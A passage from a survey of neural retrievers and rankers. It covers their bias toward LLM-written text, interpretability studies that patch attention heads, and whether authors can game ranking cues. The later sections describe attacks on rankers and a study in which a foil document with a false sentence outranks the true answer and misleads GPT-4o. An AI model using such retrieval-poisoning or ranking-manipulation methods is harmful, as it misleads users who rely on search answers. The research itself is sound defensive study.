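A preference for text written by language models may have the same origin. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) first reported this preference in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* and named it source bias. They had Llama 2 rewrite every document in SciFact and a version of Natural Questions, with the instruction "Please rewrite the following text", and mixed the originals and rewrites in one collection. The researchers and their colleagues compared 50 pairs from each dataset and rated the two versions equally relevant in all of the SciFact pairs and 98% of the Natural Questions pairs.

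Relative Δ is the nDCG for human text minus the nDCG for machine text, divided by the average of the two. Negative values mean that machine text ranks higher. On SciFact, counting only the top result, relative Δ was −47% for the dense retriever ANCE and −67% for MonoT5, which reordered BM25's list. BM25 itself ranked human text higher, with a relative Δ of +24%.

These figures make the effect on scores look larger than it is. The two versions of a document are nearly identical, so a tiny but consistent advantage decides which one ranks first. Over the top five results, where both versions often fit, ANCE's figure shrank to −14%.

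BM25 favours human text only because that text shares more vocabulary with human queries. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested BM25 and three other word-based formulas on human queries and on versions reworded by GPT-4. All four favoured human documents for the human queries and machine documents for the reworded ones.

Dai and colleagues proposed several causes for neural retrievers' preference for machine-written text, including its lower perplexity and the similar architecture of retrievers and language models. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text's words. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argued that low perplexity itself raises scores. They rewrote documents at different temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are) and found that average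 scores fell as average perplexity rose.

The estimated causal effect of perplexity on the score was negative in 16 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, and statistically significant in ten. The method first predicts perplexity from whether a human or a machine wrote the text, then relates that prediction to the score. This works only if authorship affects the score through perplexity alone. Rewriting also changes length and vocabulary, and the method attributes their effects to perplexity.

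Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the 2023 result but disputed that the preference is inherent in dense retrievers. Because earlier tests had used retrievers already trained on MS MARCO, they started from versions trained without relevance labels. The table gives relative Δ for the top result, in percent, for two of their four models.

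| Training | Contriever, SciFact | Contriever, Natural Questions | E5, SciFact | E5, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relevance labels | +20 | +18 | −117 | +51 |
| MS MARCO | −26 | −23 | −38 | −17 |
| The dataset's own human text | −17 | +96 | −10 | +44 |
| Machine rewrites of the dataset | −57 | −50 | −17 | −6 |

Without relevance labels, the preference varied by model and dataset. After MS MARCO training, the retrievers favoured machine text in all four columns, while those trained on human text from Natural Questions strongly favoured human text. The Contriever columns are more reliable than the E5 ones because training E5 on MS MARCO cut its nDCG for human text on Natural Questions from 33 to 11 (out of 100), and a damaged retriever's preferences may be a poor guide to those of a working one.

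Xion and Nejdl also compared the retriever's own perplexity on the two versions of each relevant document. The version with lower perplexity scored higher about half the time or less, which is no better than chance. This suggests that perplexity is not the main cause, at least for the models they tested.

After their BM25 study, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 neural retrievers on 14 collections in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text in all 70 pairings of retriever and collection, significantly so in 61. Results for unsupervised and general-purpose retrievers were mixed. After fine-tuning on MS MARCO, three unsupervised retrievers preferred machine text in 38 of 42 cases. On HotpotQA, however, fine-tuning almost removed Contriever's strong initial preference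 for machine text. Training on relevance labels seems to replace a retriever's starting preference with a mild one for machine text.

Their explanation is that marked answers in MS MARCO have lower perplexity and slightly rarer words than the rest of the collection, and machine text differs from human text in both ways. But across 57.6 million query-document pairs, the correlation between perplexity and score was at most 0.033 in absolute value, so perplexity accounts for at most about a thousandth of the variation in scores. If style is the cause, these two measures capture little of it.

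Huang and colleagues provide more convincing evidence from an experiment in which they trained BERT retrievers on MS MARCO and changed only the source of the negatives, the wrong answers used in training. They measured the human share of the top five places minus the machine share, giving higher places more weight. The average was −0.023 when the negatives were marked answers to other queries, −0.109 when they were unmarked passages chosen to be difficult, and −0.097 when both kinds were used. The formula for the ideal score predicts this order, because the prior term disappears when marked answers serve as negatives. However, the retriever with the weakest preference for machine text also ranked less well, and the negatives differed in difficulty, so the type of document used as a negative may not be the only cause.

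These experiments compare human-written and machine-written versions of the same content, so the reader gets the same information whichever ranks first, though the human author loses visibility when the machine-written version does. They don't show how often a less accurate machine-written page would outrank a better human-written one.

### A niche technical page

Valentini and colleagues don't regard every prior as harmful. Badly formatted commercial pages in MS MARCO are unlikely to answer most queries, and other researchers have deleted low-prior passages from an index with little loss of ranking quality. But deleting passages this way is safest in a collection like the one that supplied the labels. Scores based on labels will also barely fall if the deleted passages are ones that labelling tends to miss.

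Suppose the retriever has learned to favour overviews by 2.6, as in the earlier example, and the query is "replace outboard gearbox seal". A page with six steps for replacing the seal on one model of outboard motor will rank above an encyclopedic overview of outboard motors only if its match with the query scores more than 2.6 higher.

If overviews answer queries that much more often, the gap in their favor is a reasonable starting estimate, and a clear match can override it. But in the motor maker's own collection of repair guides, nearly all the answers are step-by-step pages, so the same gap is a shortcut. The retriever's operator may not know which case applies, because many good step-by-step pages may not have been labeled as relevant.

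A match with the query is also least likely to override the prior when the page is niche. Dense retrievers often represent rare names poorly, as Sciavolino and colleagues found, so the evidence that this page concerns the right motor may be weak. A low prior then has more effect on the page's rank, even though no other page answers the query. Valentini and colleagues found no drop in average ranking quality, only worse results for some documents relative to others, so an operator who watches the average could miss this failure.

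## Reading ranking signals inside a neural model

Anyone with a copy of a neural ranker can read every number in it and every intermediate result it computes. But the numbers have no labels, so researchers use three methods to connect them with familiar signals such as word counts. The table lists the methods in order of how much a positive result proves.

| Method | What researchers do | What a positive result proves |
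|---|---|---|
| Approximation | Predict the ranker's scores from classical features such as BM25 | The features carry enough information to imitate the scores |
| Probing | Train a small classifier to read a property from the ranker's internal numbers | The ranker's internal numbers contain the property |
| Patching and editing | Change one internal part and run the ranker again | That part affects the score, at least on the texts tested |

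### Imitating a ranker with classical features

Approximation needs only the ranker's scores, so it also works on models that a company keeps closed. Researchers compute classical features for many query-document pairs, train a simple model to predict the ranker's scores from them, and check the predictions on new pairs. Völske and colleagues used this method when they trained a random forest on axioms. Anand and colleagues use the term "fidelity" for the agreement between the simple model and the ranker.

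A simple model can also approximate a ranker's behavior on a single document. LIME, a widely used method, makes many altered copies of a text, scores each with the original model, and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's weights show which words affected the score. LIME explains classifiers, so a search system called EXS adapts it to ranking by treating the top results as relevant and the rest as irrelevant.

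In *NEAT-IR*, Sukherman, Frenk and colleagues (2026) approximated ColBERT on 48,250 query-passage pairs from MS MARCO, with five passages per query. They computed 26 features, including BM25, word rarity, the position of query words in the passage, and passage length. They trained one model to predict ColBERT's scores and another to reproduce its order of the five passages. The first model explained only 28% of the variation in scores, but the second model's order had an nDCG@5 of 0.99 against ColBERT's.

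These two results are compatible because a ranking depends only on score differences within one query, while the 28% also reflects differences between queries. The query's length and the average rarity of its words had the most influence on the predicted scores. Both are the same for all five passages, so they can't affect the order. In the model that reproduced the order, the most influential features compared the passage with the query. The unexplained 72% therefore doesn't measure how much ColBERT relies on meaning. Sukherman and colleagues also acknowledge that some of it may come from signals missing from their 26 features.

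The 0.99 is weaker evidence than it looks. Sukherman and colleagues compare it with 0.59 for a random order, but that baseline assumes that each query has one relevant passage, and they don't explain how they turned ColBERT's scores into grades. If the grades were the scores themselves, almost any order would score highly. For example, if ColBERT gave five passages scores of 24, 22, 20, 18 and 16, the reverse order would still earn an nDCG@5 of 0.91, and a random order would average 0.95.

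If only ColBERT's top passage counted as relevant, an nDCG@5 of 0.99 would mean that the features ranked that passage first for about 98% of queries. But Kendall's τ between the two rankings was only 0.38, so they ordered about 69% of passage pairs the same way. To produce both figures, the features would have to be almost perfect on the top passage and close to guessing on the other four. The 69% agreement is probably the better summary, because it is well above the 50% expected by chance but leaves almost a third of ColBERT's pairwise orderings unexplained.

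MS MARCO consists largely of factual questions with short answers, where word matching works well, and Sukherman and colleagues expect a worse fit on harder collections. Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that ColBERT computes anything like BM25 internally. For example, axioms about related words helped to predict PL2's rankings even though PL2 counts only exact matches.

### Probing for stored information

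Valentini and colleagues' classifier on frozen document vectors was a probe for relevance. Researchers can probe for any other property, such as document length, in the same way, and can train the classifier on the output of any layer of the ranker, not only its final vectors.

A probe may find information in a ranker that the ranker does not use. Suppose a model represents each document by two numbers, its length and the strength of its match with the query, and scores it by the match alone. A probe could read the length perfectly, yet length would have no effect on the ranking. For this reason, Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024) change the model's internal numbers and measure the effect on its score in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*.

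### Patching one component at a time

Chen and colleagues used activation patching on TAS-B, a dense retriever with six layers of 12 attention heads. Every head reads the vectors of the word pieces and adds its own output to them, so later layers work with the sum. Patching copies one component's output from one run of the model into another. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers take a query, such as "average snowfall nyc", and a document that answers it. They make two versions of the document, one ending with the extra word "snowfall" and the other with the filler word "a", so that both have the same length.
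2. They run the model on both versions and save all the intermediate results.
3. They run the filler version again, but replace one component's output with the one saved from the "snowfall" version.
4. They calculate how much of the gain from the extra word this replacement restores:

$$E = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{filler}}}{s_{\text{word}} - s_{\text{filler}}}$$

If the filler version scores 100, the version with the extra "snowfall" scores 102 and the patched run scores 101.5, the effect *E* is 0.75. An effect of 1 means the component restores the whole gain, and 0 means it has no influence.

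Four of the 72 heads had a large effect, and patching them restored more than the full gain. Chen and colleagues call them 0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8, where the first number is the layer, counting from zero, and the second is the head. In 0.9 and 1.6, the added word attended mostly to other occurrences of the same word, as one would expect from a component that counts repetitions. Disabling the four heads substantially lowered the model's performance.

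The heads mattered a lot for the top 10% of each query's documents and hardly at all for the bottom 10%. They seem to amplify a match that the model has already found. In BM25, by contrast, an extra occurrence of a word raises the score by the same amount whether or not the rest of the page is relevant. The added word also raised TAS-B's score less the later it appeared, on average over five queries, which fits the preference for early text in other dense retrievers.

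The choice of queries limits these findings. Chen and colleagues started with about 6,800 MS MARCO queries and kept the 100 for which the perturbation changed the scores most. Patching needs a clear change in score, so selecting queries this way is sensible for finding the heads involved, but it doesn't show how much those heads contribute to TAS-B's ranking of ordinary queries.

*Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* confirms that a few attention heads track repeated words, but it also identifies an error in the original experiment, whose code put the filler word in a different place from the one Chen and colleagues described. With the filler in the right place, only heads 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3 had a large effect. When the extra word came at the start of the document instead of the end, these three heads had a negative effect, so they don't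 simply add credit for each repetition.

Chen and colleagues also tried replacing every occurrence of a query word with a filler, and found no important heads. According to the reproduction, that test was unreliable because only about 10% of the documents contained the chosen word, so in most pairs the two versions were identical. The formula for *E* then divides by zero or by a tiny number. If the scores of the two versions differ by 0.01, a meaningless change of 0.02 in the patched score gives an effect of 2.

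The researchers who reproduced the study also added up to ten extra copies of the word. Adding another copy lowered the score in about 8% of document pairs when one had already been added, and in 39% when ten had. BM25 with Lucene's rarity weight never lowers a score for another occurrence if document length stays the same. The researchers excluded the pairs where the score fell when they measured how the heads' effects changed with repetition, so the diminishing returns they report apply only where repetition still helped. The 39% figure may also be a poor guide to normal text, because a document that ends with the same word ten times is unlike anything in the training data.

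### A circuit that resembles BM25

Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Pathway to Relevance*, traced a larger part of the calculation in a small cross-encoder, a 12-layer version of MiniLM trained on MS MARCO. They used path patching, which shows which later components receive a head's output. Activation patching doesn't show this, because a patched head can influence the score through many later components.

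Path patching needs four runs. The first two save the intermediate results for the two versions of a document. In the third, the researchers patch one earlier head, keep every other component at its original value, and recompute only one later component. In the fourth, they insert that recomputed output into the original run and measure the change in score. They start with the components that feed the score directly and work backwards to find what feeds those.

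Lu and colleagues did this with two kinds of added word. To "Quebec is a small city in Canada", for example, they added either "Quebec" again or the related word "Toronto". They identified three groups of heads:

- Thirteen matching heads, in layers 0 to 8, connect query words with similar words in the document. The attention a head gives to a pair of words correlated with the similarity of the words' vectors, at 0.50 on average, against 0.13 for the other heads. The sum of this attention over the whole document works like a word count in which related words earn partial credit.
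- Two heads, in layers 8 and 9, spread information about matches for the rarest query words across the whole query. BM25 has no equivalent, because it scores each query word separately.
- Four relevance-scoring heads, in layer 10, collect the match information from the query words and pass it to the position where the model computes its score. One gives most of its attention to the rarest query words and another to the commonest.

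In *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, an earlier version of the paper, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) report how strongly each relevance-scoring head's attention to a query word correlated with the word's rarity. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.88 for three heads and 0.21 for the head that favours common words.

The matching heads are essential to the model. When Lu and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with average values, the mean score fell from 5.1 to −4.4 for documents with an extra query word and from −2.0 to −4.6 for documents with a related word added.

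The components that handled exact matches were nearly the same as those that handled related words. The sizes of the heads' direct effects on the score correlated at 0.99 between the two tests, although exact matches moved the score more. Disabling the exact-match heads to remove a word-overlap shortcut would therefore probably damage matching by meaning too.

Lu and colleagues also looked for saturation like BM25's. They had GPT-4o write sentences that referred to a query word by pronoun, such as "It is in Canada. It is fun", and then replaced the pronouns with the word one sentence at a time. For most of the matching heads, attention to the word rose sharply with its first occurrence and only slightly after that, much as a document's score does in BM25.

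The evidence on document length is contradictory. Lu and colleagues report in the main text that attention to matching words fell as they added irrelevant sentences, but in the appendix they report that it rose, although the relevance score fell. This model does seem to lower the score of a padded document, unlike the BERT and T5 rankers in ABNIRML, but they haven't shown how.

### Word rarity in the embedding matrix

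BM25 also uses the rarity of each word. A cross-encoder processes one document at a time, so it can't count how many documents contain a word and must have learned word rarity in training. Lu and colleagues looked for this information in the embedding matrix, which stores the vector the model starts with for each of about 30,500 word pieces, before it uses any context.

Singular value decomposition writes the matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, ordered by size. In the largest one, all the rows point in the same direction, so one number per word piece describes how far its vector extends that way. This number had a correlation of −0.71 with the word's idf in MS MARCO, so rarer words tend to have lower values.

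Like a probe's results, this evidence doesn't show whether the model uses the number, so the researchers changed it for one word at a time. For the query "computer science department number", they wrote one document that repeated "computer" and another that repeated "science". Changing the number for "computer" as if the word were rarer raised the first document's score more than the second's. Changing it the other way had the opposite effect. The score didn't always move steadily, and some larger changes partly reversed the trend.

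As the researchers made a word look rarer, the relevance-scoring head that favours rare words gave it more attention at an intermediate step of the scoring. This shows that a single number per word controls much of that word's weight in the score.

It is less certain that the number represents rarity itself. A correlation of −0.71 leaves about half of its variation unexplained, and rare words differ from common ones in other ways. The most common words are mostly grammatical, like "the" and "of", so the number might partly separate content words from grammatical ones. The edit also changes the word's vector in both the query and the document, so some of the effect may come from stronger matching instead of a higher weight.

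### How much of the ranking the circuit explains

To see whether these parts account for the model's scores, Lu and colleagues built a linear stand-in. Apart from a constant, it predicts the score as

$$\hat{s}(q,d) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i\, r_i + b_i\, M_i + c_i\, r_i M_i\right)$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the rarity of query word *i* according to the embedding matrix, and *M*ᵢ is a weighted sum of the word's attention to the document in the thirteen matching heads, with a learned weight for each head. The weights *a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ and *c*ᵢ are fitted. The product *r*ᵢ*M*ᵢ corresponds to BM25's product of word rarity and word frequency.

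The researchers fitted a separate stand-in model for each query length, using the ten documents that BM25 ranked highest for each query in 12 BEIR collections, and tested each model on held-out data. For comparison, they also fitted a linear model to random numbers.

| Scores from | Median correlation with the cross-encoder's scores | Mean nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder | – | 0.510 |
| Linear stand-in | 0.84 | 0.451 |
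| BM25 | 0.46 | 0.527 |
| Random numbers | 0.00 | 0.350 |

The stand-in follows the cross-encoder's scores far more closely than BM25 does. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers fitted the stand-in to those scores and took its inputs from inside the model. BM25 needs only the text, but the stand-in summarizes the cross-encoder's last steps, so the thirteen matching heads have to run first.

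The stand-in also ranks the documents worse than plain BM25, partly because BM25 selected all ten of them. Relevant pages that use different words from the query, where a cross-encoder has its biggest advantage, may never have reached the list. Even the full cross-encoder did slightly worse than BM25 here, although cross-encoders beat BM25 by a wide margin on the TREC queries. These lists therefore can't show what the neural model adds to word matching.

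The stand-in lacks something the cross-encoder uses, since it reached only 0.451 on the same lists where the cross-encoder reached 0.510. A correlation of 0.84 leaves about 30% of the variation in scores unexplained. The missing part may matter most between documents with similar scores, where a ranking is easiest to get wrong. Lu and colleagues suggest that it could come from non-linear steps, parts of the network they didn't study, or knowledge of the world that the model learned before its ranking training.

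They describe the stand-in's ranking quality as an 88.4% alignment with the cross-encoder, which is roughly the ratio of the two nDCG@10 values. This ratio doesn't measure agreement. By the same calculation, the random numbers would reach 69% and BM25 103%. The rank correlation between the stand-in and the cross-encoder, which averaged 0.66, is more useful because it compares the order of the documents.

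Lu and colleagues identified the circuit with tests built on 10,000 query-document pairs from Chen and colleagues, who had chosen the queries because changes to a query word had a large effect on TAS-B's scores. Such pairs are good for finding a word-matching mechanism but may exaggerate its importance.

At most, the evidence shows that this cross-encoder contains a mechanism much like BM25, extended to related words, and depends heavily on it. This is stronger evidence that a neural ranker uses the old cues than any test of scores alone. The model also combines several cues at once, which may help explain Câmara and Hauff's near-chance results. But patching can't show whether the model gives word overlap too much weight.

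### Neural rankers and formulas with hundreds of parts

BM25 has two constants and is unusually easy to interpret. A search engine might instead use a weighted sum of 200 hand-made signals, such as BM25 on the body text, query words in the title, links from other pages and the age of the page. An engineer can list the signals, look up their weights and set any weight to zero. If the weight on title matches is 0.5, each extra match adds 0.5 to the score.

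The effect on rankings is much harder to foresee. Anand and colleagues point out that people struggle to interpret an explanation with hundreds of features, even when they understand each one. The signals also overlap, so an engineer who sets the weight on BM25 to zero may find that pages still gain from repeating the query's words, because the title and heading signals reward repetition too.

If ranking signals can multiply or override one another, 200 signals form 19,900 pairs that might interact. The decision trees that Nardini and colleagues trained on 253 word features have this problem, even though a person defined each feature. To learn how such a system treats long pages or repeated words, engineers have to edit pages and compare the scores, as researchers do with a neural ranker.

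Engineers can find every direct input to a hand-made formula by reading its list of signals, but a neural ranker has no such list. A hand-made formula can accidentally favour machine-written pages too, if they score well on its signals, but an engineer can then trace the advantage to particular signals.

Removing a cue is also less exact in a neural model than in a formula that adds up separate signals, where setting a weight to zero always removes that signal's contribution. Lu and colleagues tested 17,537 cases in which adding an obscene word to a document had significantly raised its score. They changed the word's value in the embedding matrix to make it count for less. The document with the obscene word then ranked below the original in 80% of cases, while nDCG fell by only 1.4%. This is promising for a simple edit, but it failed in the other 20% even though the researchers knew exactly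 which words to target.

Patching also requires access to the model's internal activations. An operator who rents a reranker from another company usually can't see these and has to rely on approximation and edits to the text. The causal studies described here cover two small models, TAS-B and MiniLM, and their findings may not carry over to a ranker with billions of parameters.

An open neural ranker can be easier for outsiders to study than a search company's ranking formula, because the company can keep its formula and weights secret. Anyone can download an open neural ranker and repeat an experiment on it, as researchers did when they corrected the TAS-B study.

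Search companies could also build rankers that are easier to read from the start. Anand and colleagues report that most such designs are only partly interpretable. One of them, ExDocS, reorders documents using features people can understand. In a user study, people found it more interpretable than EXS, which explains an existing ranker, but ExDocS ranked documents less well.

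## Whether page authors can exploit the cues

Anyone who can download a neural ranker can look for ways to game it. But a page author can use a cue only if they can change it and the change raises the page's rank. Such an edit counts as exploitation only if it also leaves the page no more useful to readers.

Moving the answer to the top of a page is easy and raises the page's score with most dense retrievers. It also saves readers time, so a search engine loses little by rewarding it, and operators can weaken the cue with balanced training data. Repeating the subject's name is just as easy but doesn't help readers. Rewriting the page with a language model also takes little effort. Dai and colleagues' rewrites kept the same information, so any rank they gained was undeserved.

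A page's rank also depends on the scores of competing pages. An edit that adds three points to a page's score won't raise its rank if the next page up is four points ahead.

### Pairs of documents that differ in one cue

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, the 2025 study that found a preference for early evidence, tested other cues in the same way. It used Re-DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia articles with annotated facts, such as that Albert Einstein studied at the University of Zurich. The researchers used templates to turn each fact into a question, such as "Where was Albert Einstein educated?", and kept the questions for which a single sentence in the article named both the subject and the answer. For each of 250 questions per test, they moved, replaced or added text around that sentence to build two documents that differed in one property.

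| Property | First document | Second document | Result for six dense retrievers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer presence | Opens with a sentence that names the subject and the answer | Opens with a sentence that names only the subject | The two Dragon models recognised the answer best; Contriever without MS MARCO training scored the second document higher |
| Early position | Answer sentence comes first | Answer sentence comes later | All scored the first document higher |
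| Literal match | Uses the query's form of a name | Uses another form, such as "New York City" for "NYC" | All scored the first document higher |
| Brevity | Answer sentence alone | Answer sentence and the rest of the article | Strong preference for the first document |
| Repetition | Answer sentence and two others that name the subject | Answer sentence and two others that don't | Preference for the first document, the weakest of the four cues |

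The researchers report a paired t-statistic for each test, which is the average difference in score divided by its standard error. For Dragon+ and short names, the literal-match test gave 16.6. With 250 pairs, the average difference was therefore about 1.05 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, the document with the matching name scored higher in about 85% of pairs. The preference is consistent, but the t-statistic doesn't measure how many places a matching name would move a page in a real list of results.

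Both documents contain the answer in every test except the one for answer presence, so neither ranking order is a mistake. The tests show that the retrievers use the cues, and that the cues often affected the score more consistently than the answer's presence did. A page without the answer might therefore be able to use the cues to rank higher.

Before building the tests, the researchers examined 60 ordinary retrieval failures and noted the likely causes, sometimes more than one per failure. Long documents were a likely cause of 33, missing answers of 19, literal matching of 11, repetition of 6 and position of 2. Position had a large effect in the controlled test but rarely seemed to cause ordinary failures.

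### A page that combines several cues

The combined test compared two documents. One was short and repeated the subject's name but never gave the answer. The other contained the answer sentence, with four unrelated sentences before it and the same four after it. A retriever choosing at random would pick the document with the answer half the time.

| Retriever | Year of the paper that introduced it | Chose the document with the answer |
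|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 2021 | 0.4% |
| Contriever, trained on MS MARCO | 2021 | 0.8% |
| RetroMAE | 2022 | 0.4% |
| COCO-DR | 2022 | 2.4% |
| Dragon RoBERTa | 2023 | 0.8% |
| Dragon+ | 2023 | 1.2% |
| ColBERT, second version | 2020 (original design) | 7.6% |
| ReasonIR-8B | 2025 | 8.0% |

Most of these models were two to four years old when the study appeared. ReasonIR-8B, a newer retriever with eight billion parameters, did best but was still wrong on 230 of the 250 questions. Models that scored well on ordinary benchmarks didn't choose better either. Of the six single-vector models compared, Dragon RoBERTa had the highest nDCG@10 on Natural Questions, at 0.55, but it chose correctly on only two of the 250 questions. The researchers didn't test BM25, any cross-encoder or the large embedding models of 2025, so the result applies to older dense retrievers, ColBERT and one recent model.

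The test is also harsher than most real searches. In the published example, the question is who publishes the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, and the answer sentence sits in the middle of a text about a town in Nigeria. A low score for that document is partly justified, since nearly all of it is about something else. A real page that answers the question would usually be about the game. The experiment shows that a foil can beat an answer surrounded by unrelated text, but not how often it would beat an ordinary page. Comparing the foil with the original Wikipedia article would be a fairer test.

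The researchers then gave documents to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and asked the same questions, to mimic a system that answers from retrieved text. With the answer document, the two models answered 93.6% and 88.0% of questions correctly. With the foil, their accuracy was about the same as with no document. The much-quoted 34% drop below that level came from adding a sentence with a false answer to the foil. Five of the six dense retrievers ranked this altered foil above the answer document for every question, and the sixth, Contriever, did so for 98.8%.

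The cues made the retriever choose the document with the false sentence, and that sentence misled the language model. The models also saw only one document at a time. A system that supplies ten documents would usually include some that contradict the false claim, though the experiment can't show whether the model would then base its answer on those.

### Publishers who revise their pages

Algorithmic attacks on rankers predate these tests. In 2022 Yumeng Wang, Lijun Lyu and Avishek Anand showed that small changes to documents could significantly degrade BERT rankers, and other researchers attacked neural rankers by replacing words with synonyms.

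Ranking competitions are closer to what authors do. Each player receives a query and a short starting document, then revises the document over several rounds. After each round, the players see everyone's documents and the new ranking, but never the ranking function. In the earliest competitions, where the ranker was a set of decision trees using hand-made features, students learned to imitate whichever document had just won. Such imitation can mislead authors. In an extreme case described in *Driving the Herd* (2021), researchers planted a top-ranked document that lacked the query's words, and students removed those words from their own documents although the ranker rewarded using them.

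Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Competitive Retrieval*, compared a ranker of that older kind with a neural one. Over ten rounds, 84 students wrote documents of up to 150 words, and each document competed on three queries for the same information need. The older ranker, LambdaMART, used nine features, including word counts, BM25, length and a BERT score. The neural ranker was BERT alone, trained on MS MARCO. The table counts documents that ranked first for at least one of the three queries.

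| Ranker | AI writing tools | Won one query | Won two | Won all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMART | Allowed | 17.9% | 17.0% | 65.1% |
| LambdaMART | Not allowed | 17.7% | 15.2% | 67.0% |
| BERT | Allowed | 62.9% | 28.5% | 8.6% |
| BERT | Not allowed | 65.7% | 27.6% | 6.7% |

Under BERT, a document that ranked first for one wording of a query usually didn't rank first for the others. This made it harder for an author to rank first across a whole topic than under the feature-based ranker. It doesn't necessarily mean BERT is harder to fool, because some of the large variation in its rankings across wordings may be error that happens to hinder authors.

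Paid assessors judged more than 97% of the students' documents relevant. At least three of five assessors called a document keyword-stuffed in 9% of cases when students worked without AI tools and in 6% when they used them. Quality judgments were distributed the same way under BERT and the older ranker, so BERT didn't attract more stuffing, at least from students the researchers had warned not to do it.

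Language models can also do the revising. In *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models*, Bardas, Mordo and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4o past rankings and had it edit documents, then entered two versions of this editor into a live competition against students. The ranker was E5, a dense retriever. They measured success by scaled promotion, which is the number of places a document gained divided by the most it could have gained, so a rise from fourth to second scores 0.67. Quality and relevance are the shares of documents that most assessors called valid and relevant, respectively.

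| Author | Scaled promotion | Quality | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor shown pairs of ranked documents | 0.098 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Students in the same games | 0.029 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Editor shown whole ranked lists | 0.050 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Students in the same games | −0.013 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Both editors improved their rank more than the students did and wrote relevant documents more often. One editor also wrote better documents than its opponents, while the other wrote worse ones. Rank gains like these are mostly what a search engine is meant to produce, so they're weak evidence of exploitation.

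Bardas and colleagues also tested the editors on records of past competitions, where rival documents couldn't change in response to the edits. The gains under E5 were 0.241 and 0.341, several times larger than in the live games. Rivals' responses don't explain all of this difference, because the live games also used different queries and included unchanging documents. In the recorded games, the editors gained about as much under LambdaMART (0.345 and 0.315), which uses hand-made features, as under E5, a dense retriever.

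### Many rounds of optimisation

Competitions among students run for seven to ten rounds. In *CSP*, Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) simulated longer ones with language models as publishers. Four or five copies of the same model, each with a different persona, competed for 30 rounds on each of 30 commercial queries. The rankers were E5, Contriever and BM25.

The documents grew more alike over the rounds. With Google's Gemma as the publisher, only about half of the five documents in each ranking were still distinct by the end, because the models had copied one another. Assessors' quality grades for the top-ranked documents declined slightly. In games set up for comparison with a student competition, the models' quality grades were 2.3 to 2.7 out of 3, against 2.05 to 2.15 for the students, but their relevance grades were slightly lower. Telling the models not to copy kept more documents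 distinct but lowered both quality and relevance in most rounds.

Swapping BM25 for a dense retriever had little or no effect on the documents' similarity, diversity, quality or relevance, which gives little support to the claim that neural rankers create new openings for authors to exploit. The publishing model and its prompt had a much larger effect. This suggests that herding comes from authors copying winners, which can happen under any ranker. However, these measures could miss some differences between rankers, since two rankers could reward different tricks and still leave the documents equally similar.

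In Nachimovsky and colleagues' competitions, AI tools instead increased diversity, as students who used them produced documents less like those of the previous round. Those students chose their own tools and prompts, while the simulated publishers all used the same model. Diversity may therefore fall less on a web where authors use many different models.

Keeping the ranker secret gives only limited protection. In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) trained language models on pairs of the models' own revisions, using only the order in which a ranker had placed them. The trained models beat models that relied on prompts alone, and they remained effective with ranking functions they hadn't trained on. The models may have learned a shortcut that rankers share, or they may have learned to write more relevant text.

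The most direct study of repeated optimisation against a large language model is by Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*. They simulated 20 rounds in six subject areas, with 20 queries in each and five to ten documents per query. Each round had the same steps:

1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the documents five times in shuffled order, and the simulation averaged the ranks.
2. A simple classifier compared the top tenth of documents with the rest on 25 features, such as word count, number of headings and similarity to the query, and picked the five that best predicted success.
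3. GPT-5.4-mini rewrote about 29% of the losing documents to bring those five features closer to the winners' averages, under instructions to preserve the facts.

At five points in the simulation, Claude Haiku 4.5 graded every document from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. The researchers measured alignment, the rank correlation between a document's closeness to the winning profile and its quality grade. An alignment of 1 would mean that the closest documents were also the best, and 0 that there was no relation. Similarity in the table is the average similarity between documents that answer the same query, and all figures are for the start and end of the simulation.

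| Subject area | Alignment | Quality | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 → 0.063 | 3.51 → 3.62 | 0.731 → 0.720 |
| Video games | 0.129 → 0.062 | 2.27 → 2.23 | 0.334 → 0.348 |
| Books | 0.022 → 0.004 | 3.02 → 2.84 | 0.406 → 0.419 |
| Web | 0.202 → 0.095 | 2.91 → 2.83 | 0.513 → 0.517 |
| News | 0.164 → 0.060 | 2.20 → 2.19 | 0.517 → 0.524 |
| Debate | 0.104 → 0.039 | 3.03 → 3.03 | 0.626 → 0.628 |

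Alignment fell in all six areas, by 0.068 on average. When the researchers rewrote documents towards randomly chosen features instead, alignment barely changed in retail and debate and fell by 0.036 in news, compared with 0.104 in the main experiment. Rewriting towards the features that predicted rank therefore reduced alignment more than rewriting alone.

The damage was small, however. Alignment was weak to begin with, so the winning profile was never a good guide to quality. Alignment also changed unevenly. In news it was 0.191 after 15 rounds, above its starting value, so a simulation that stopped there would have shown an improvement. Quality fell clearly in books, slightly in web and video games, and rose in retail. Diversity hardly changed, although the simulation's full name includes "content homogenization". Its publishers received only target values for features and never saw the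 winning texts, so they couldn't copy one another as the publishers in *CSP* did.

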